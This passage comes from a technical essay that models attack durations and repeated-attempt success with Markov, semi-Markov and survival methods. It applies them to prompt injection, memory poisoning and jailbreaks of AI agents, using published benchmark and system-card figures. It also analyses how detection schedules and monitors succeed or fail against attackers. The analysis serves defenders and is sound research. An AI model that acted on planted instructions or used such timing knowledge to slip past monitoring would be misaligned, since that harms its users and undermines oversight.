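| Three exponential stages of 4 hours | 1.4% | 94% | 6.7 hours | 42% |
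| Exactly 12 hours | 0% | 100% | 2 hours | 37% |
| 1 hour in 90% of attacks, 111 hours in the rest | 90% | 90% | 101 hours | 83% |

Variable attack times help the attacker here because shortening an attack raises its chance of escaping detection more than lengthening it by the same amount lowers it. For example, attacks of 6 and 18 hours escape detection 61% and 22% of the time, for an average of 41%, while two attacks of 12 hours each escape 37% of the time. With this kind of detection and a mean of 12 hours, the chance of escape is at least 37% and can be arbitrarily close to 100%, depending on the distribution, so the mean alone gives a defender very little reassurance.

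The shape of the distribution matters most for early deadlines. If an attack has three stages, a one-stage model overstates the chance of finishing within 2 hours by a factor of about 11 and slightly understates the chance of finishing within a day.

The distribution of detection times also matters. Suppose the defender replaces constant monitoring with one thorough review a day, and attacks begin at random times. The average time until the next review is still 12 hours, but the attacker now wins 57% of the time if the attack has one exponential stage, 51% if it has three, and 50% if it always takes 12 hours. All three figures are higher than before because, of attacks that take more than an hour, the daily review catches only 4% in the first hour, while constant monitoring catches 8%. The three figures are also closer together, so wrong assumptions about the distribution of attack times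 matter less when the defender reviews on a fixed schedule.

### Semi-Markov models

A semi-Markov model still predicts the next state from the present one alone, but the time spent in a state can follow any distribution. *From Tracepoints to Timeliness* (2025), which uses such models to analyse running software, describes them with a transition probability $P_{ij}$ and a time distribution $F_{ij}$ for each move. The chance that the process goes from state $i$ to state $j$ within $t$ hours of entering $i$ is

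$$Q_{ij}(t)=P_{ij}\,F_{ij}(t).$$

The probabilities $P_{ij}$ alone define an ordinary Markov chain, called the embedded chain, which records the order of the states but not the time spent in each. At the moment of a move, the current state is enough to predict the future. Between moves, the prediction also depends on the time since the last move, as Kreidl (2025) explains in *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems*, an unreviewed manuscript.

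Some results need only the average times. Kreidl notes that the long-run average cost of an attack-and-defence process depends on the embedded chain and the mean duration of each move, whatever the shapes of the distributions. The same is true of the eventual chance of harm and the mean time to absorption. If we keep the embedded chain and the mean waits of the email assistant's continuous-time model but make every wait a fixed length, these stay at 1/3 and 4.83 days. The chance of harm by a deadline changes a good deal:

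| Waiting times | Harm by day 5 | Harm by day 10 | Harm eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 12% | 27% | 33% |
| Fixed, with the same means | 0% | 33% | 33% |

With fixed waits, every harmful attack succeeds on day 7, so a review would stop all of them on day 6 but none on day 8.

The shape still affects the eventual chance of harm. In the race above, the attacker won 50%, 42% or 37% of the time depending on the shape, and those percentages are transition probabilities in the embedded chain. An analyst who has only average times for the attack and for detection must assume a shape to calculate the probability. That assumption is unnecessary if the analyst has counted how often attacks succeed before detection, because the count can be used directly.

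Semi-Markov models need more data. The email assistant's chain has six possible moves, so the exponential version needs six rates. If each move has its own two-parameter time distribution, the semi-Markov version needs 15 numbers: 12 for the times and three for the probabilities of taking each exit from the three states. This assumes that the analyst knows which family of distributions to use. Estimating the shape from data requires many observed times for every move. These are hard to collect because detection cuts attacks short. If an attack is stopped after three hours, we know only that the move would have taken longer than that.

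*All Infections are Not Created Equal* (2021) uses training data on ordinary malware to estimate how long infected computers stay in each state before they attack others. It divides time into intervals and predicts the interval in which an attack will come, which avoids choosing a formula but gives only an approximate time. Almasizadeh and Abdollahi Azgomi (2009), in *Intrusion process modeling for security quantification*, instead use uniform distributions to represent both the attacker's skill and the system's ability to detect and interrupt the attack. A uniform distribution needs only an earliest and a latest time, which an expert may be able to guess, but it assumes that no attack takes longer than the latest time. An attack time spread evenly between 0 and 24 hours would give the attacker a 43% chance of winning the earlier race against constant monitoring.

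Semi-Markov models are also harder to use when the defender cannot see the state. Kreidl points out that the hidden Markov model's belief update generally fails for a semi-Markov process if observations don't coincide with the moves between states. The defender then has to estimate both which state the agent is in and how long it has been there. Exponential waits avoid this problem because the time already spent in a state doesn't affect how much longer the agent is likely to stay.

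### Phase-type models

A phase-type distribution describes the time a small Markov chain takes to reach its absorbing state. The total time for the three 4-hour stages is an example. Although each stage's duration is exponentially distributed, someone who measured only the total attack time would see few very short attacks and a peak at 8 hours.

If $\alpha$ is the row of starting probabilities and $G$ is the matrix of rates among the phases, then

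$$P(T\le t)=1-\alpha e^{tG}\mathbf 1,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. The mean is $-\alpha G^{-1}\mathbf 1$, which uses the same inverse as the expected times in the email assistant's chain. The whole model remains a Markov chain, so all the earlier calculations still work. The time already spent matters only because it is evidence about which phase the attack has reached.

Putting phases in sequence makes the total time less variable. With $k$ equal phases, the standard deviation is the mean divided by $\sqrt k$. Having each attack follow one of several phases with different speeds makes the time more variable, as with the mixture of quick and slow attacks in the table. With enough phases, these models can approximate any distribution of positive times as closely as needed, but nearly fixed times need many phases. A standard deviation of one-tenth of the mean takes 100. Fewer are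 enough to approximate the attacker's chance of winning the race. With $k$ equal phases, that chance is $(k/(k+1))^k$, which is 0.386 at ten phases, close to the 0.368 for a fixed time.

Models with more phases need more data to fit. A loop-free model with three phases can need five parameters for a single waiting time, while an exponential distribution needs one. The phases often can't be observed, and different arrangements of them can produce the same distribution, so a good fit to total times does not show that an attack has three steps.

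*Time-Dependent Analysis of Attacks*, by Arnold, Hermanns and colleagues, uses phase-type distributions to add time to attack trees. The analyst gives each basic step its own distribution, and the method combines them into a distribution for the whole attack. The number of phases can grow quickly as distributions are combined. Two three-phase steps done in sequence need six phases, but if an attacker works on both at once and needs only one to succeed, the model needs nine, one for each pair of phases. Five steps attempted at once this way would need 243. Much of the paper therefore covers how to replace large representations with smaller equivalent ones.

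### How long people take to break in

The best-known evidence for exponential attack times comes from experiments with students at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes the pilot, which targeted 22 Unix workstations in everyday use and their shared file server. The researchers planned to use 10 to 15 attackers, all final-year computer engineering students who had ordinary accounts on the system and a strong interest in computers. They planted no flaws, but they banned some attacks that might have affected other users. They wanted to measure how much effort a single attacker needs for a breach, and they relied partly on the students' own reports.

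Based on this and similar experiments, *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) proposed that attackers go through three phases. Breaches are rare in the learning phase, much more frequent in the standard attack phase, and rare again in the innovative phase, when attackers have to find new methods. The companion paper, *Security intrusion process* (1997), attributes breaches in the learning phase to "pure luck".

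Jonsson and Olovsson reported exponential times between breaches for the standard phase only. Over the whole experiment, the breach rate was low, then high, then low, so a single exponential distribution would not fit. A Markov chain could still model the whole experiment if its state included the attacker's phase and each phase had its own breach rate. The evidence for the standard phase is also limited, because the participants were students with similar training and the phases were identified from the same data used to support the exponential fit. The companion paper says only that the times "seem to be" exponential.

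Other models nevertheless use the experiments' results. *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2005) studies attacks on industrial control systems and uses a different distribution for each of three situations. An exploit here is a working method of using a flaw to break in.

| Attacker's situation | Distribution | Average time |
|---|---|---|
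| Has a suitable exploit ready | Beta, with a maximum of 5 days | 1 working day |
| Knows of a flaw but still needs an exploit | Gamma | 5.8 days for each flaw tried |
| Has to wait for a new flaw | Exponential | About 30 days between new flaws |

The one-day average comes largely from the student experiments, in which a team of two took about 4 hours per breach. McQueen and colleagues doubled the 4 hours in case each member had spent that long, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. They chose the beta and gamma curves by reasoning about what each situation should look like. The gamma distribution is a phase-type distribution, equivalent to two exponential phases averaging 2.9 days each. But they used only the means in the final estimate, so the results can't be used to check whether the curves are right.

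McQueen and colleagues had some evidence for the exponential curve, since an earlier study of operating systems could not reject a constant rate of discovery for new flaws. However, their formula for the average wait does not fit that assumption. It subtracts half the average gap between new flaws, because an attack will on average begin midway through a gap. This would be correct if flaws appeared at regular intervals. If the gaps are exponential, the expected wait from any moment is the full average gap of 30 days, because an attack that begins at a random time is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one. For an expert who can use any flaw, the formula gives 21 days, including the time to get an exploit, while exponential gaps would give 36.

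*A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (Hannes Holm, 2014) tested the exponential assumption on far more data, using the intrusions detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. A log-normal distribution fitted the times between intrusions significantly better than an exponential, and a Pareto distribution fitted the time to the first intrusion better. The time to the next intrusion tended to fall as a computer suffered more intrusions.

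Both distributions allow for many short times and a few extremely long ones. Under a Pareto distribution, the hazard is inversely proportional to the time that has passed, so a computer that has gone 200 days without an intrusion is about half as likely to suffer one the next day as a computer that has gone 100 days. The hazard can fall even if no individual computer becomes safer with age, because the most exposed computers tend to suffer intrusions early and those that remain are the safer ones.

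Jonsson and Olovsson measured the effort between breaches by similar attackers who were actively trying to break in. Holm measured calendar time across a varied population of computers, including periods when nobody may have been attacking, so his results do not refute theirs. Holm's results are better evidence of how often an organisation will see intrusions than of how long an attack takes once it has begun. Jonsson and Olovsson's standard-phase result is more relevant to attack duration, but it covers a much narrower group of attackers and targets.

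### Timing in attacks on AI agents

Neither study measured how long a hostile note stays in an agent's memory before the agent acts on it, or how fast automated attackers complete each stage. Jonsson and Olovsson's students had to find their own way into conventional computers. In an attack on an agent, much of the wait may instead depend on what the victim does.

Scheduled tasks are the clearest departure from exponential waiting times. In the CarryoverBench tests, agents acted on most planted instructions the first time they ran their task lists, so the timetable largely determines when harm occurs. Suppose an agent runs its tasks every day at 9:00, attackers plant instructions at random times of day, and a daily scan finds every planted instruction. A scan at 8:00 catches 96% of attacks in time, missing only instructions planted in the hour before the tasks run, while a scan at 10:00 catches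 4%. With either schedule, the average wait is 12 hours for both the scan and the task. A model with exponential times would therefore put the chance of catching an attack at 50% in both cases, and would not show the benefit of simply moving the scan to 8:00.

If the requests that retrieve a note from long-term memory arrive independently at a constant rate, and each has the same chance of making the agent act on the note, the time until it acts is exponentially distributed. Many office tasks are more regular. If the employee in the email example files invoices every Thursday, a note stored on Monday is unlikely to affect the agent's actions before Thursday, when the risk rises sharply. Measuring time in requests instead of hours removes nights and weekends from the model, but the weekly cycle remains.

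Existing tests of agent memory provide little information about how long a planted memory takes to have an effect, because the researchers decide when to make the request that triggers it. The tests measure whether the memory works once that request arrives. A defender can estimate the time until such a request from a user's ordinary logs, without running any attacks, by recording how much time passes between requests on each topic. Combining these intervals with the test results would give a waiting-time distribution for that user, but it would not account for a change in the user's habits or an attacker who chose the topic with those habits in mind.

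Automation can change the shape of the distribution of attack times as well as its mean. The attack with three exponential stages, each averaging 4 hours, has a mean of 12 hours. If software cuts two of the stages to an average of 6 minutes each while the third still depends on the user, the mean falls to 4.2 hours. The next table compares this attack with one that reaches the same mean by speeding up all three stages equally.

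| Attack | Mean time | Finished within 2 hours | Attacker beats detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 hours | 1.4% | 42% |
| All three stages equally faster | 4.2 hours | 17% | 72% |
| Two stages cut to 6 minutes each | 4.2 hours | 36% | 74% |

The two faster attacks do about equally well against constant monitoring, but the one with a single slow stage is twice as likely to finish within 2 hours. Its total time is now close to exponentially distributed because one stage accounts for nearly all of it. Speeding up the other two stages further would barely help the attacker, whose chance of beating detection cannot exceed 75% while the wait for the user stays the same.

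These calculations assume that the defender can detect the attacker during all three stages, which is false if the attacker prepares on a separate copy of the system. For example, the long search in *Share-Borne AI Virus* took place before any simulated victim received the hostile file. If the two shortened stages are preparation of this kind, the defender could never have detected the attacker during them, and the attacker's chance of success was already 75% before automation. Faster preparation would then not change each attack's chance of success, but it would let the attacker launch many more attacks.

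## Does the chance of success stay constant over attempts and steps?

An attacker who can launch many attacks needs only one of them to succeed. If every attempt succeeds with the same probability $p$, whatever happened before, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

This constant-hazard formula is the discrete counterpart of the exponential waiting time. With $p=1\%$, it gives a 9.6% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and a 63% chance in 100. It is convenient because one measured success rate is enough to forecast any number of attempts. The forecast goes wrong if the attacker learns or the defender responds. It can also go wrong if neither changes, because some targets are easier than others.

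### Easy and hard targets

Suppose an attack has a 0.4 chance per attempt against half of all email assistants and a 0.01 chance against the other half. Each assistant's own hazard never changes, so each waiting time is memoryless. An attacker who picks one assistant at random, without knowing which kind it is, faces these odds:

| Attempts made | If all failed, chance that the assistant is a weak one | If all failed, hazard at the next attempt | Actual chance of success by now | Constant-hazard formula, $p=0.205$ |
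|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 38% | 15.7% | 20.5% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 27% | 11.5% | 33% | 37% |
| 5 | 7.6% | 3.9% | 49% | 68% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 1.3% | 54% | 90% |

The average hazard drops from 0.205 to 0.013 although no assistant has become safer. The weak assistants are compromised early, so after ten failed attacks almost all of those left are strong. A "not yet compromised" state that covers both kinds is not Markov, for the same reason that the "idle" state covering both clean and poisoned agents was not.

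If the attempts on each target are independent, the formula can overstate but never understate the chance of breaking into one randomly chosen target. This is because $(1-p)^k$ curves upward as a function of $p$, so its average over a mix of targets is at least as large as its value at the average $p$. Fitting $p$ to later results doesn't remove the error. An analyst who saw 54% success within ten attempts would calculate a hazard of about 7.6% and forecast more than 99.9% success within 100 attempts, but the true figure is 82%.

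The formula is right, however, for an attacker who makes one attempt on each of ten different assistants chosen at random. That attacker has a 90% chance of at least one success, compared with 54% for one who makes all ten attempts on the same assistant. This assumes the attempts have nothing else in common. If the attacker sends the same poorly worded email to all ten assistants, it will tend to fail on all of them.

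Real targets differ by degree and don't fall neatly into two kinds. A common choice for describing such differences is the beta distribution, a flexible family for numbers between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $a$ and $b$. If the success probabilities of the targets follow it, the average hazard after $k$ failures is

$$\frac{a}{a+b+k},$$

and for large $k$ the share of targets still standing is proportional to $k^{-a}$. This is a power law, in which every tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the surviving share by the same factor, $10^{-a}$. With $a=0.3$, about half of the remaining targets survive each tenfold increase. After many attempts, nearly all the targets that remain have tiny success probabilities, so the exponent depends only on how common such targets are. Results from repeated sampling of a language model can therefore follow a power law even if every single prompt has a constant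 chance of success. The Pareto distribution that Holm fitted to the time before a computer's first intrusion is a power law of the same kind.

### A flat curve can hide two opposite effects

Attackers who learn from their failures push the hazard up, which can cancel the decline that comes from losing the easy targets. In the example, the average hazard without learning falls from 20.5% at the first attempt to 15.7% at the second. Suppose that the attacker learns enough from the first failure to raise the chance of success by 30% against every assistant, from 0.4 to 0.52 and from 0.01 to 0.013. The average hazard at the second attempt is then

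$$\frac{0.5\times0.6\times0.52+0.5\times0.99\times0.013}{0.795}=20.4\%.$$

Every assistant that survived the first attempt is now easier to compromise, but a plot of the hazard by attempt would be almost flat. The improvement in the attacker's skill offsets a decline that would otherwise appear. A tester with no reason to expect that decline might wrongly conclude that the constant-hazard formula holds.

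The average curve alone can't separate the two effects. The tester can separate them by fixing all the attacks in advance, so that the attacker learns nothing, or by recording results for each target and comparing each target with itself.

### Repeated prompt injections against Claude models

Some of Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models, give success rates for prompt injection over several attempts. Substituting the one-attempt rate for $p$ gives a direct check of the formula. The longest series is for Claude Opus 4.5. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. VentureBeat gives figures for Opus 4.6 controlling a computer through its graphical interface, and Schneier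 on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

| Model and test | Success with 1 attempt | Number of attempts | Constant-hazard formula | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, same benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |
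| Opus 4.8, indirect injection benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, same benchmark as Opus 4.8 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates success in every row, though the rows can't be used to rank the models because the tests differ. The error is modest at 10 or 15 attempts and large at 100 or 200. For Opus 4.6, the success rate was 78.6% within 200 attempts, but a constant hazard would have produced that rate by the eighth. Rounding does not explain the gap in the last row, because even a true one-attempt rate of 0.15%, the lowest that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2% within 15 attempts.

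For Opus 4.5, the three figures imply an average hazard of 4.7% at the first attempt, about 3.9% over the next nine and about 0.65% over the last ninety. A simple mixture reproduces the figures. If each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success on 63% of the test cases and no chance on the other 37%, the success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts are 4.7%, 34.0% and 63.0%. This is weak evidence that such immune cases exist, because a model with two adjustable parameters will often come close to three observations. A power law can also be drawn through the results for 10 and 100 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, the mixture still gives 63%, while the power law gives 79%. The published figures stop too early to show which is closer, which matters to a defender who expects an automated attacker to keep trying.

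Differences between test cases are one possible cause of the falling hazard. Another is that testers try their most promising attacks first, which would make later attempts succeed less often even against identical cases. Whatever the cause, any learning during these tests was too weak to offset it.

When an attack never succeeds, the results can't show whether its chance of success changes over attempts. VentureBeat reports no successes in 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a success rate of zero across 129 test scenarios for Opus 5 as a browser agent. A constant, rising or falling chance of success could produce either result, as long as it stayed low enough.

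Few other developers publish the figures needed for this check. When VentureBeat compared the safety documents for Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3 models and Meta's Llama models, only Anthropic's showed how success rises with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score, which can't be converted into the risk from a persistent attacker. An average success rate of 1% could mean that 1% of attempts succeed against every target, or that every attempt succeeds against 1% of targets and none succeed against the rest. After 100 attempts on each target, the attacker would have succeeded against about 63% of targets in the first case and 1% in the second.

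### Attacks written in advance

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, studied jailbreaks of chat models rather than injections into agents. They wrote the prompts for each conversation beforehand and ran the same conversation up to ten times against the same model, so the attacker could not learn between attempts. Any fall in the average hazard must come from differences between the conversations, from the judging or from chance.

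They tested their own set of conversations and four older sets on five models, with two language models as judges. This makes 50 combinations, each with results for five and for ten trials. The constant-hazard formula is too high in all 100 comparisons, though by very different amounts:

| Conversations, target and judge | Success in 1 trial | 5 trials: formula | 5 trials: observed | 10 trials: formula | 10 trials: observed |
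|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSafe, GPT-4.1-mini, Llama Guard | 1.9% | 9.1% | 3.6% | 17.5% | 4.4% |
| MultiBreak, GPT-4.1-mini, Llama Guard | 74.8% | 99.9% | 85.7% | Over 99.9% | 88.4% |
| RedQueen, DeepSeek 7B, Llama Guard | 18.5% | 64.0% | 48.9% | 87.1% | 62.8% |
| RedQueen, DeepSeek 7B, GPT-4o-mini | 2.9% | 13.7% | 12.9% | 25.5% | 22.5% |

In the first row, the average hazard falls below 0.2% after five trials. A few conversations worked often and the rest hardly ever did, so more trials added little. In the last row, the hazard is nearly constant. The last two rows use the same conversations and target, so changing the judge changed both the height and the shape of the curve.

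Both judges made many mistakes on this target. The GPT-based judge matched human raters on only 13% of sampled DeepSeek replies, and Llama Guard wrongly flagged 60% of the replies that the raters considered harmless. Repeated trials magnify false alarms, so a judge that wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies at random will report at least one success in 40% of ten-trial runs even if the attack never works. Although the individual percentages are unreliable, the pattern across all the combinations is convincing evidence against a single common hazard.

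### Hazard within a conversation

The attempts in an ongoing conversation do not start afresh, since each message adds to what the model has already read. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that medical researchers use for the time until death or relapse, allows for this by giving each turn its own hazard. If $h(u)$ is the hazard at turn $u$, the chance of getting through $t$ turns is

$$S(t)=\prod_{u=1}^{t}\bigl(1-h(u)\bigr).$$

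This reduces to $(1-p)^t$ when all the hazards equal $p$. The method also uses conversations that end without a failure, counting them as having survived up to the last observed turn, with the time of any later failure unknown.

*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) applied survival analysis to 36,951 conversation turns across nine language models. Each conversation began with an exam-style question that the model answered correctly. Up to eight follow-up messages then challenged the answer, such as by asking whether the model was sure or claiming that an expert disagreed. The event being timed was the first wrong answer, which is at best a proxy for compromise, because a model that drops a correct answer under pressure will not necessarily obey instructions hidden in an email.

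Their results show that the hazard rose. In a test set of 140 conversations, 88 failed within eight turns, at turn 5.7 on average. If the hazard had been constant or falling, each turn would have had at least as many first failures as the next, so the average could have been no later than turn 4.5. A constant hazard that produced 88 failures would have put it at turn 3.9. Some conversations were easier to derail than others, which by itself would make the average hazard fall, so the hazard probably rose more steeply within individual conversations. The rise may not be due to conversation length, because the follow-ups used eight kinds of pressure and the hazard at a given turn also depends on which kind the model faces.

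Li and colleagues put more weight on testing a different assumption, proportional hazards. The Cox model, a common survival model, lets the basic hazard take any shape over time but assumes that each risk factor multiplies it by the same amount at every turn. They found that this assumption failed for abrupt changes between consecutive messages, whose effect varied over the conversation. That is a reason to avoid the simplest Cox model, but not evidence about whether the basic hazard is constant.

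Abrupt changes were associated with a much higher hazard, while a large total amount of change over the conversation was associated with longer survival. Li and colleagues interpret the second result as adaptation by the model. At least for the statistical models that summarise each conversation as a whole, the result could instead arise because longer conversations have more time to accumulate change.

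They also used a fitted model to build a monitor that estimates the risk of failure in the next two turns as $1-S(t+2)/S(t)$. Under a constant hazard with no other information, this estimate would be the same at every turn, so the monitor would be useless. In the test set, the monitor raised an alarm before the failure in 76% of failing conversations and raised a false alarm in 19% of those that stayed correct. Whether such a monitor would help against attacks on agents is unknown.

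### Hazard over successive strategies

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applies the same mathematics to agents with tools. The attacker in its tests is the user, who wants help with an illegal task, so the results concern misuse more than indirect injection. An automated tester tried up to ten strategies per task, with at most ten turns each, and stopped at the first success. The paper measures time in strategies rather than turns.

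They score each agent by adding up the share of tasks on which the tester had succeeded by the first strategy, by the second, and so on up to the tenth. If the tester eventually succeeds on 60% of tasks, the total is 6.0 when every success comes with the first strategy but only 0.6 when every success comes with the tenth. An ordinary attack success rate would be 60% for both agents, although an attacker with a small budget would find the second much harder to compromise.

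To compare languages, Talokar and colleagues gave each harmful task its own baseline hazard, which could change from one strategy to the next. This deals directly with the problem of easy and hard targets, because it compares each task with itself. For an agent based on Qwen3-Next, attacks in Telugu had a hazard between 0.44 and 0.74 times that of attacks in English. For Gemini 3 Flash, attacks in Urdu had a hazard between 1.18 and 2.08 times that of attacks in English. These ratios are valid whether the baseline hazard is rising, falling or constant, so we cannot infer from them which it is.

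Another of their results may reflect a falling hazard. They scored how much of each harmful task the agent completed and kept the best score over all strategies. GPT-5.1 averaged 29.7 out of 100 with five strategies and only 34.1 with ten, and the other four agents gained between 3 and 5 points. If the scores were success rates and the hazard were constant, GPT-5.1 would have reached about 51% with ten strategies. But the scores include partial credit, and they stop rising on a task once a strategy succeeds, so the comparison is only suggestive.

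### A drop in safety scores is not a hazard

Cao, Jing and colleagues (2025) built 4,053 dialogues of 3 to 10 turns in English and Chinese for *SafeDialBench* and tested 19 models on them. A language model scored each reply for safety from 1 to 10. For attacks based on false reasoning, the scores fluctuated over the first three turns and fell clearly after the fourth, most of all for ethics and aggression.

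The average score at turn five includes every dialogue, while a hazard would include only those in which the model had stayed safe through turn four. The benchmark also supplied the earlier part of each dialogue from a prepared script, so the model was not continuing from its own replies. The script writers steered the dialogues towards the attacker's goal, so later prompts may be harder to answer safely. A rising hazard is therefore one of several possible reasons for the lower scores late in these dialogues.

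To calculate its overall success rate, the benchmark gives each dialogue the score of its worst reply and counts the attack as successful if that score is below 7. A longer dialogue has more replies that could score below 7. If every reply had a constant 5% chance of scoring below 7, the attack would succeed in 14% of 3-turn dialogues and 40% of 10-turn dialogues. A higher success rate in longer dialogues is therefore not evidence that the model weakens as the dialogue goes on.

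### Success over a chain of tasks

When attacks differ in their chance of success, assuming a constant average rate makes forecasts too high for repeated attempts on one target, where one success is enough, and too low for a chain of steps, where the attacker has to pass every one. Suppose half of all attacks pass each step with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1. The average is 0.5, which as a constant rate would give a 6% chance of passing four steps. The actual chance is 33%, because the attacks that pass the first step are mostly the strong ones, which raises the pass rate at the second step to 82%.

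*SynChain* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured success over chains of one to five tasks. The attacker had compromised the agent's language model before deployment, and the harmful influence then had to pass from task to task through material the agent itself saved, with no further contact from the attacker. A run counted as a success only if the harm happened at the last task and not earlier.

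Their appendix models the success rate for a chain of $N$ tasks as

$$P_N\approx\eta\,\gamma^{N-1},$$

where $\eta$ is the chance that the harmful action works once the influence has arrived, and $\gamma$ is the chance that the influence survives one more task. They assume that $\gamma$ is the same at every step, on the grounds that the tasks within a chain are of similar kinds. They call the result "an analytical argument rather than a precise predictive model". The next table compares the success rates without any defence to two versions of the formula, one fitted to the first two lengths and one to the shortest and longest.

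| Tasks in the chain | Observed success | Ratio to the previous length | Formula with $\gamma=0.84$ | Formula with $\gamma=0.33$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.89% | | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| 2 | 83.34% | 0.84 | 83.3% | 32.2% |
| 3 | 35.56% | 0.43 | 70.2% | 10.5% |
| 4 | 6.67% | 0.19 | 59.2% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 1.11% | 0.17 | 49.9% | 1.1% |

No constant value of $\gamma$ comes close to fitting the ratios, which fall from 0.84 to 0.17. A defender who extrapolated from the two shortest chains would therefore overestimate success over five tasks by a factor of about 45.

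The observed figures are averages over three agent programs. They match the paper's detailed results for only one of its three harmful goals, the leaking of private data. If they come from that goal alone, they represent 89, 75, 32, 6 and 1 successes in 90 runs each. Over all three goals, the first three averages are 98.5%, 80.7% and 32.2%. Including the runs with defences gives 94.4%, 72.6% and 26.6%, with ratios of 0.77 and 0.37. The early fall is therefore well supported, but the last two ratios are not, because they depend on six successes and one. An audit of 100 runs also found that the automated judge had wrongly counted 4 of 68 harmless runs as attacks, so the single success over five tasks may be an error.

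Differences between runs would have made the ratios rise along the chain, so something stronger must have pulled them down. The agents also did worse on legitimate tasks in longer chains, but their completion rate fell only from 87% with two tasks to 59% with five. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the decline in attack success to summarising and truncation, which remove the harmful content from what the agent carries forward. Nothing restores that content in *SynChain*, and *Share-Borne AI Virus* likewise found that hostile text degraded with every copy unless an outside service restored it.

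### What the falling ratios leave open

The ratios in the table only approximate survival probabilities, because each chain length was a separate experimental condition with the harm set for a different task. The 32 successes over three tasks are therefore not a subset of the 75 over two. An attack that acted too early would also count as a failure, even though its influence had survived. Longer chains have more tasks at which this could happen, which would lower the success rate even if no harmful content was lost.

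Even if the ratios were true survival probabilities, they could not test the Markov property, because a Markov chain whose transition probabilities change from step to step can reproduce any falling series of totals exactly. The assumption that fails here is time homogeneity (constant transition probabilities) in a model with only one surviving state.

A chain with constant probabilities can also produce falling ratios if it has more states. Suppose each task damages an intact copy of the harmful content half the time and destroys a damaged copy 80% of the time. A copy that starts intact has a 1, 0.60 and 0.53 chance of surviving the first, second and third tasks, each given survival so far. These chances fall because damaged copies become more common among the survivors, even though the transition probabilities never change. An analyst who recorded only "survived" or "lost" would see the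 chance of loss rise and might look for a cause in the later tasks.

Testing the Markov property would require following individual runs, because totals by chain length don't show how each run went from task to task. The analyst would compare runs whose saved material is in the same condition after the second task and check whether what happened at the first task still helps to predict what happens at the third.

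### An upper bound that does not hold

Zhang and colleagues also try to limit $\gamma$ from above. For the influence to survive a task, the agent must retrieve it, it must come through summarising intact, and the model must act on it. With probabilities $p_{\text{ret}}$, $p_{\text{ctx}}$ and $p_{\text{exe}}$ for these three events, they claim that

$$\gamma\le p_{\text{ret}}\,p_{\text{ctx}}\,p_{\text{exe}}.$$

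If survival means that all three happen and the events are independent, this is an equality. They argue that the limit still holds when the events are dependent, because a positive correlation between failures would push the joint survival probability below the product. Positive correlation has the opposite effect. For any two of the events, the successes have the same correlation as the failures, so if it is positive, the chance that both succeed is above the product of their separate chances. Similarly, two safeguards that tend to miss the same attacks have a joint miss rate above the product of their separate miss rates.

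The paper's own example of a shared cause, an overfull context window, shows that the product of the separate success rates is not an upper limit. Suppose the window overflows in 20% of tasks, and retrieval and summarising both fail when it overflows but never otherwise. Each succeeds 80% of the time, so the product is 64%, but both succeed together 80% of the time. Over four further tasks, each with a fresh 20% chance of overflow, the influence would survive with probability 41%, above the supposed upper limit of 17%.

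Whatever the dependence between the three events, the chance that all of them occur is at most the smallest of their probabilities, and the same bound applies to any set of stages that an attack must pass. This still supports part of their conclusion. If at every task at least one of the three has a probability of no more than 0.8, given survival so far, the chance of surviving $n$ further tasks is at most $0.8^n$, so success must eventually become rare in long chains. But this can take many more tasks than the product of the three probabilities suggests, so a defender who relied on the product would underestimate how long a compromise can last.

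## Adaptive adversaries: from fixed chains to decisions and games

Each transition probability in a chain depends on both how the system responds and what the attacker does, so it can change when the attacker adapts. An attacker might react to the current state of the attack, for example, by sending a second hostile email after a filter blocks the first. Another might not know the target's weaknesses at first but learn them from failed attempts. An attacker who knows which defence is in use can also redesign the attack to get past it before the first attempt.

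*Adversarial Markov Games* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023), which studies attacks on image classifiers, calls an attack "adapted" if its designer has tailored it to a known defence and "self-adaptive" if it adjusts itself as the system responds. An attack can be both, and when a paper reports a test against "adaptive attacks", the term may refer to either kind.

A chain fitted to attack logs describes one attacker policy against one defence. If $\pi(a\mid i)$ is the chance that the attacker takes action $a$ in state $i$, and $P(j\mid i,a)$ is the chance that this action leads to state $j$, the logs show only the mixture

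$$P^{\pi}_{ij}=\sum_a \pi(a\mid i)\,P(j\mid i,a).$$

A new attacker policy changes $\pi$, and a new defence can change $P(j\mid i,a)$. For example, Pulipaka and colleagues reported three very different rates for planting a false memory in Kimi-K2.6, one with no defence, one with a defence that the attacker ignored and one with a defence that the attacker had adapted to. All three are correct values for the same arrow in a diagram. The LAAS group's two measures of effort also differed only because they assumed different attacker policies on the same graph.

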